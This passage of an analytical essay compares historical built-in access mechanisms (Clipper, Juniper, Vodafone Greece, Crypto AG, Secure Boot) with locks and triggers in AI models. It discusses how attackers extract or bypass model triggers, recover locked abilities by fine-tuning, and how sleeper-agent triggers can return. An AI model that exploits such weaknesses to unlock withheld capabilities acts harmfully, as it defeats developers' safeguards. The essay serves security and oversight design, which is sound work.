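James Comey, the FBI's director, said he wanted a front door rather than a back door, with clear legal rules. That answers an objection to secrecy, but legal rules don't make a key harder to steal. His stronger argument was that attackers will exploit any weakness they find, so designing access in from the start is safer than improvising it when the police arrive with a warrant. The Greek exchanges had access designed in from the start, although Vodafone was running it without the component that kept the records.

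In 2019 the US attorney general, William Barr, argued that no product is perfectly secure and that people should weigh the added risk against the crimes that access would help to solve. That is a reasonable comparison, but neither Barr nor "Keys Under Doormats" gave numbers for it. The evidence on the benefit is mixed. In 1992 the FBI predicted that within three years it would be able to understand at most 40% of its wiretaps, which did not happen. Blaze found that in 2010 investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. But those figures predate default encryption in popular messaging apps.

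Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, offered the kind of concrete design the group had asked for. Under his 2018 proposal, each phone would store its passcode encrypted so that only the manufacturer could read it. Police who had the phone and a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, and once they had opened the phone, it would lock itself against further changes. A thief would therefore need both the manufacturer's decryption key and the phone, and the owner could see that someone had used the access. Ozzie argued that manufacturers could guard this key because they already guard the keys that sign software updates.

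### Access that has lasted

Ozzie's comparison is a useful test because the cases above are a biased sample. Newspapers report failures, but rarely investigate keys that stayed secure. Abelson and colleagues themselves describe the known abuses of legally required wiretap functions as a small but troubling number of cases.

One of the best-documented successes is the key at the top of the internet's domain name system, which translates names into network addresses. Computers that check signatures use the key to recognise genuine address records. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, keeps it in tamper-resistant devices at two sites. Each site has seven designated outsiders, and at least three of them must take part before anyone can use the key there. ICANN uses the key about four times a year and broadcasts the proceedings. The original key served from 2010 until a planned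 replacement in 2018, and no misuse has come to light. The certificates that PCs use for Secure Boot, which checks their start-up software, date from 2011.

These keys have had advantages that an escrow key would lack. A few people use them on a fixed schedule, whereas thousands of police officers would want an escrow key at short notice. A forged signature has to reach the target computers, where someone may notice it, but decrypting a recorded message leaves no trace on anyone else's machine. Most importantly, computer owners want forged updates to be rejected and have no reason to remove the check, whereas Clipper's users had good reason to get around theirs.

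Hidden access can also last. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, and used rigged machines to read their messages. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen on suspicion in 1992, but many other customers kept buying. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the details in 2020, two years after the CIA had sold the last of the business. The secret access worked for the agencies for decades, but it left customers' messages exposed throughout that time.

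A long record without a known failure also doesn't prove that built-in access stayed secure. A software update happened to expose the taps in Athens, and Juniper's altered constant went unnoticed for three years. Unauthorized people may have gained control of other built-in access without anyone finding out.

### What carries over to AI models

The table compares the failures. The time runs from the introduction of the access to its first known failure.

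| Access | Meant to be controlled by | What went wrong | Did the attacker need the original key? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Two US agencies | Users could send a false LEAF | No | 1 year |
| Dual_EC_DRBG in Juniper's firewalls | Unknown | An intruder replaced Q | No | 4 years |
| Vodafone's wiretap function | Police, through the company | Intruders took over the exchanges | There was none | About 1½ years |
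| US wiretap systems | Police, through the companies | Hackers broke into the networks | Not public | Up to 30 years |
| DVD encryption | The film industry and player makers | Programmers extracted a key, then broke the cipher | At first | 3 years |

Only the DVD case is known to have begun with a stolen key. Most of these attackers bypassed the key, although much of the debate about built-in access concerns how well someone can guard it. Splitting a key among five trustworthy people would not have protected Clipper or stopped the intruder at Juniper.

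Clipper's weakness carries over most directly to open-weight models. Blaze could test as many false LEAFs as he liked on his own card without anyone noticing. A person who downloads the chemistry model can test phrases in the same way, on as many computers as he can afford. Clipper at least used a sealed chip, which Blaze never opened. A chip can also lock itself after too many wrong attempts, which a downloaded model can't do. Tracking functions in AI chips are more like Clipper, since a chip's owner has to defeat hardware as well as software.

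The DVD case also shows how protection can weaken over time. The industry couldn't repair discs it had already sold, so every later advance in code-breaking could be used against the same 40-bit keys. Developers can't repair published model weights either. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone finds a new method that extracts a model's trigger, the chance that the trigger is still secret is 59% after five years and 12% after twenty. The developer can protect its next model against the new method, but people will keep the old one. If the old model contains dangerous knowledge, people may still want to unlock it for as long as that knowledge is useful.

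Juniper's experience applies to both released and unreleased models, because an intruder as well as an insider can replace the public key in a signature check. Comparing the file in use with the approved one would have found nothing at Juniper, because the official release was already altered. The developer should therefore have someone outside the company confirm that each release contains the published key. This would catch the kind of change Juniper missed, in which replacing one number gave someone else control of a working mechanism, but it would not expose a trigger hidden in the weights.

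A model that stays on the developer's servers has much more in common with the access that lasted. Its users can't remove the check or test it in private, and the developer can repair a flaw for everyone at once. But the Greek exchanges were also under their operator's control, and intruders still used them for months. For a model on a server, the equivalent of Vodafone's missing list is a record of who was authorised to unlock it. A separate computer can compare that record with the unlocked sessions that took place.

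## Replacing keys and retiring access mechanisms

A developer who learns that a key has leaked must install a new key and disable the old one. Disabling the old key is usually harder, and for some mechanisms it is impossible. The table compares what has to happen after a leak.

| Mechanism | What has to happen | Who must act | Copies that stay exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check on a server | Close the account or change a setting | The developer | None |
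| Trained trigger, model on a server | Train the old trigger out and a new one in | The developer | Any copy that someone has stolen |
| Trained trigger, downloaded model | The same, then a new release | The developer and everyone with a copy | Every old copy |
| Public key in downloaded weights | Put a new public key in every copy | The developer and everyone with a copy | Every old copy |
| Withheld weights | Change the public part of the model and withhold new weights | The developer and every licensed user | Every old copy of the public part |
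| One chip's identity key | Remove the chip from the list of trusted chips | Whoever runs the checks | None, but the chip's owner may need a new one |
| Manufacturer's public key, fixed in the chip | Replace the chip | Every owner | Every chip with that key |

Replacing a key or retiring an access mechanism on a server takes minutes and applies to everyone at once. A thief who was using the old one keeps the answers he already has but can't use it to get more.

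A trained trigger takes longer to replace, even on a server. The developer can filter the leaked phrase out of incoming messages the same day, but a filter for the exact words would miss near copies, like the synonyms that unlocked IdentityLock. A lasting fix requires training the model to ignore the old phrase. This is easier than removing an unknown trigger, because the developer can include the phrase in the training examples and measure how often it still works.

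If people have downloaded the model, the developer can only publish a new version and ask them to switch, and those who do will mainly be people who posed no danger. A company that uses the chemistry model in its products may well switch, since it doesn't want its customers to unlock dangerous answers, but someone who wants those answers will keep the old version.

If an access mechanism checks signatures, the developer can partly solve the problem of replacing keys by using certificates, as web browsers do. The weights contain the public half of a main key, which the developer keeps offline and uses only to sign certificates for working keys. Each request includes a signature made with a working key and that key's certificate. If a working key leaks, the developer can certify another without changing the weights. But the old certificate still works on downloaded copies, because a model without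 a clock or memory cannot detect that a certificate has expired or been cancelled.

Chips can do better because they can have memory that the owner can't easily reset. Some processors have room for several public keys, along with one-way fuses that disable a key permanently. This lets the manufacturer replace a leaked key a few times, but only if owners install the update that blows the fuse, and a smuggler who benefits from the leaked key will not install it.

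### Locks made by withholding weights

A password-locked model still contains the ability it hides, so a little fine-tuning can bring it back. Some developers instead remove a small but important part of the weights and give it only to authorised users. The removed weights are the key, and without them the model produces little better than random guesses.

Fine-tuning causes trouble for this kind of lock too. If the owner adapts the locked model to a new task, training can teach the remaining weights to manage without the missing ones. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, proposed a method called AdaLoc that avoids this by restricting every update to the key:

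$$
\kappa=\{(i,\theta_i): i\in S\}
\qquad
\theta_i^{\text{locked}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i\in S\\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Here κ is the key, θ_i is the i-th weight, and S is the set of positions that belong to the key. The owner chooses S by adding up the absolute values of each neuron's weights and taking the 5% of neurons with the largest totals. Later training changes only the weights in S, so the owner can send authorised users a new key without resending the whole model.

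Large weights work well for this because they affect the output most. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, updating the 5% of neurons with the largest weights in one network gave 81.14% accuracy, compared with 81.97% for updating all of them. Updating a random 5% gave 51.90%, and updating the 5% with the smallest weights gave 28.42%.

The researchers then locked a larger image classifier and adapted it to three new tasks. They compared AdaLoc with three earlier locks of the same general kind. The table gives the percentage of images the model classified correctly.

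| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no lock | 93.07 | 94.27 | 87.35 |
| AdaLoc, with the key | 92.60 | 91.26 | 88.88 |
| AdaLoc, without the key | 10.01 | 10.00 | 1.02 |
| Earlier locks, without the key | 81.71 to 90.29 | 80.07 to 93.40 | 76.26 to 87.01 |
| AdaLoc, after an attacker's fine-tuning | 28.3 | 26.6 | 6.1 |

The first two tasks have ten categories and the third has 100, so AdaLoc's results without the key match random guessing. Authorised users lose a little accuracy on some tasks. The loss was larger in a tweet sentiment test, where one language model scored 66.20% with AdaLoc and 74.50% with ordinary fine-tuning.

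The attack in the last row was probably weak, so its failure is limited evidence that the lock is secure. The attacker had up to a fifth of the task's data, which for CIFAR-10 means 10,000 labelled photographs. An ordinary network trained from scratch on that many usually reaches well over 50% accuracy, so an attacker who reached only 26.6% would have done better to train a new network than to use the stolen one. The paper also did not test distillation or added adapters against AdaLoc, and relied instead on an analysis of an earlier lock. It mentions an estimate that cracking a network might take a supercomputer millions of years, but that applies only to guessing the missing numbers, and an attacker can retrain the network without knowing them.

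This convenience also makes a leaked key more damaging. Because AdaLoc's public part never changes, a leaked key will always turn it back into the version the key came from, even for someone who obtains the public part years later. New keys contain different numbers, but the thief doesn't need them. The old key and the public part already give him a complete working model, which he can adapt to new tasks himself. If the owner changed the public part with each release, an old key would at least not work with the new one. Wang and colleagues recommend changing the key after each update, but leave rotation and revocation after a leak to future work.

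The keys are also large. For a language model with 8 billion weights, 5% is 400 million numbers, or about 800 megabytes at two bytes each. The researchers want to store the key in a processor's protected memory, which they say is about 10 megabytes on typical devices. They tested only models that classify images or text, and note that the important weights may be more spread out in models that generate text.

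AdaLoc also locks all of a model's abilities. A company could use it to license a whole model, but the developer of the chemistry model wants the public to have all its other abilities.

### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates

Microsoft's replacement of its 2011 Secure Boot certificates shows that renewing keys across many machines takes a long time, even when no key has leaked. Cybersecurity Dive puts the number of machines at more than one billion.

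Secure Boot lets a PC run start-up software only if the software has a signature the PC trusts. Microsoft (2025) describes its hierarchy of keys. The PC's manufacturer usually owns the top key. The enrolment keys below it, including Microsoft's, authorise changes to two lists in the PC's firmware. One list contains the certificates the PC trusts, and the other contains software and signers it must reject. This structure lets Microsoft replace a certificate through an ordinary software update.

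The 2011 certificate for Microsoft's enrolment key expired on 24 June 2026, the certificate for other companies' start-up software on 27 June, and the one for Windows itself on 19 October. Microsoft had prepared replacements in 2023. In February 2024 it planned to introduce them in phases, because a mistake could leave PCs unable to start (Redmond Channel Partner, 2024). Two years later, Microsoft was installing them automatically on most PCs with the monthly updates (Help Net Security, *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices*, 2026). PCs running versions of Windows that no longer get updates did not receive them.

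The replacement was unfinished when the first certificates expired. The news site Windows Latest (2026) reported that a "meaningful number" of PCs still lacked the new certificates, and that Microsoft would continue installing them for months. Microsoft had also paused the change on some PCs with firmware faults (Windows Latest, *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs*, 2026). Some older machines would not accept the new certificates. One of the site's writers gave up trying to fix a desktop PC and replaced its motherboard (*Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems*, 2026).

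Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) reports on one organisation with about 3,700 Dell and Lenovo machines. Of the roughly 2,800 it processed first, about 30 locked and required a recovery key. The staff had the keys, so they lost time but no data. One organisation isn't a representative sample, but if the same rate of about 1% held across a billion PCs, ten million would lock.

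Expiry also does not revoke a certificate. PCs that missed the change still start and install ordinary Windows updates. Microsoft points out that software already signed with the 2011 certificate for other companies remains trusted on any PC that still lists that certificate. But PCs that missed the change lose new entries in the list of software to reject, because Microsoft can no longer sign them with a key that those PCs accept. Windows Latest gives the example of BlackLotus, malware discovered in 2023 that got past Secure Boot on fully updated PCs by exploiting flaws in older start-up software that Microsoft had not yet revoked.

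Microsoft had good reason to separate the two steps. If it had made every PC reject the old certificates in June, those still using old start-up software would have failed to start. But if someone had stolen one of the old private keys, Microsoft would not have had years to prepare. It would have had to choose between stopping those PCs from starting and leaving PCs open to forged software.

The update system's own keys also need to be replaced over time. Microsoft will replace the certificates for Windows Update during 2027, and PCs that aren't ready could stop getting security fixes, according to *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026).

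Microsoft took more than three years to replace its keys, even though it had a separate key for authorising replacements and an automatic way to deliver them, and most owners wanted them. The developer of a downloadable model normally cannot update other people's copies, and some of those people will prefer the old key.

### When the cryptography ages

A signature scheme can fail even if no private key leaks. If someone finds a fast way to compute private keys from public ones, they can forge signatures for every public key in use, as if all the private keys had leaked at once.

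The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December 2026 make this risk more immediate. They are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before anyone found them. The companies did not name the affected schemes or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. But they will now move their own systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, and their most critical systems sooner. They had expected this to take several more years. US federal agencies have until the end of 2031 to adopt post-quantum signatures on their most important systems, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

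Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports a National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. By contrast, a forged signature is useless against a server that has stopped accepting the old signature scheme. But a downloaded model with the old check will keep accepting forgeries for as long as anyone has a copy.

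The new standards may need replacing too. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. The attack would beat older methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses, and an independent panel of 21 cryptographers agreed that it falls far short of breaking the standard. But Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the type of problem ML-DSA relies on (quoted in Anews, *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption*, 2026). The panel expects others to improve the attack soon (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*), and recommends continuing the move to the new standards while combining schemes that rely on different mathematics.

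### Longer signatures

Changing the scheme is harder than changing a key, partly because post-quantum signatures are much longer. The table below compares Ed25519, which uses elliptic curves, with two post-quantum schemes. ML-DSA-44 is the smallest version of ML-DSA and the standardised form of Dilithium2. SLH-DSA is NIST's backup and uses different mathematics, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. The table shows the SLH-DSA version with the shortest signatures in the 2024 standard.

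| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Signature written as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 88 characters |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 3,228 characters |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 10,476 characters |

A trigger has to carry the whole signature. An Ed25519 signature takes up about one line of a prompt, but an ML-DSA-44 signature fills more than a page. The small pictures that could not hold a Dilithium2 signature have 3,072 colour values. Using the lowest bit of each gives only 384 bytes, less than a sixth of what the signature needs.

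Certificates for working keys make each request longer, because it then contains the working public key, the main key's signature on that key and the working key's signature on the request. Together these take 160 bytes with Ed25519 and 6,152 with ML-DSA-44. Web connections have the same size problem. Agreeing on an encryption key for one takes 2,272 bytes with a lattice scheme and 64 with a modern elliptic-curve one (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*).

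The check itself has to change as well, because Ed25519 uses points on a curve and ML-DSA uses polynomials. A developer who built an Ed25519 check into a model's weights can't simply replace the public key, and has to build a new check, test it and release the model again. If a chip's check is a fixed circuit, the owner needs a new chip.

One precaution is to require two signatures from the start. Pairing ML-DSA-44 with Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme, adds only 64 bytes, and an attacker then has to break both. But the companies didn't identify the weakened schemes in their statement, so it's unclear how much protection Ed25519 will add. For a model that nobody can update, ML-DSA-44 with SLH-DSA-128s would be a more cautious pair, at 10,276 bytes per request.

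During a change of signature scheme, the check must require both the old and the new signature. Accepting either one lets people who haven't switched still get in, but it also lets an attacker use whichever scheme is weaker. The system then gains nothing from the new scheme until it stops accepting the old one.

### Showing that a mechanism is gone

A developer may eventually want to remove an access mechanism altogether and convince other people that it has done so. The obvious test is to try many inputs and see whether any of them causes the special behaviour. Suppose an auditor starts with a probability p that the mechanism is still there, and each test input has a chance q of triggering it if it is. After n independent tests with no sign of the mechanism, the probability becomes

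$$
P(\text{still there})=\frac{p\,(1-q)^n}{p\,(1-q)^n+(1-p)}
$$

If p is 50% and one input in 10,000 sets off the mechanism, 30,000 clean tests reduce the probability that it is still there to about 5%. A carelessly trained trigger might be that easy to set off. For a signature check, q is around 2^-128, and the probability is still almost exactly 50% after a trillion clean tests, because the auditor would see the same results whether the developer had removed the check or left it in place.

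A test with the key is much more informative. Before installing a secret phrase, the developer can publish a hash of the phrase combined with a long random number, which prevents people from guessing the phrase from the hash. After removing the mechanism, the developer gives the phrase and the number to an auditor, who checks them against the hash. The auditor then tests whether the phrase works on the old version and fails on the new one. Without the test on the old version, the auditor couldn't rule out that the developer had published the hash of a phrase that never did anything.

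A signature check can be tested without revealing the private key. The auditor chooses a request, and the key holder signs it for use on both the old and new versions. The request should be harmless, since anyone who records the signed request can replay it on old copies. A secret phrase is riskier to reveal because it opens every old copy to any question, so the developer may have to show it privately to a few auditors, whom everyone else has to trust. Claude's refusal string didn't have this problem because it was public, and any customer could test it after Anthropic withdrew it.

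A trained trigger can also stop working and later return, as it did after the pirate training in the replication of "Sleeper Agents". An auditor should therefore fine-tune a copy of the new version in several ways and repeat the test with both the phrase and near copies of it. The developer would do better to build the new version from weights saved before the trigger was added, though this requires repeating any useful training that came after it. The auditor can then check the training records instead of relying only on the model's answers.

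Other mechanisms need different evidence that they have been retired. For a gate on a server, the auditor can read the program and confirm that the servers run that version. For a chip, the manufacturer can blow a fuse that disables the function, but a buyer who distrusts the manufacturer would have to inspect the silicon to confirm it. Withheld weights are the easiest to retire because the owner can publish them, which leaves no secret to protect and lets anyone put them back and check that the model works.

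Even a test with the right key shows only whether that key still works. After Juniper first repaired its firewalls, a test with the intruder's key would have found nothing wrong. But the repair restored an earlier constant, and anyone who held a key to that constant could have used it if the other flaws remained.
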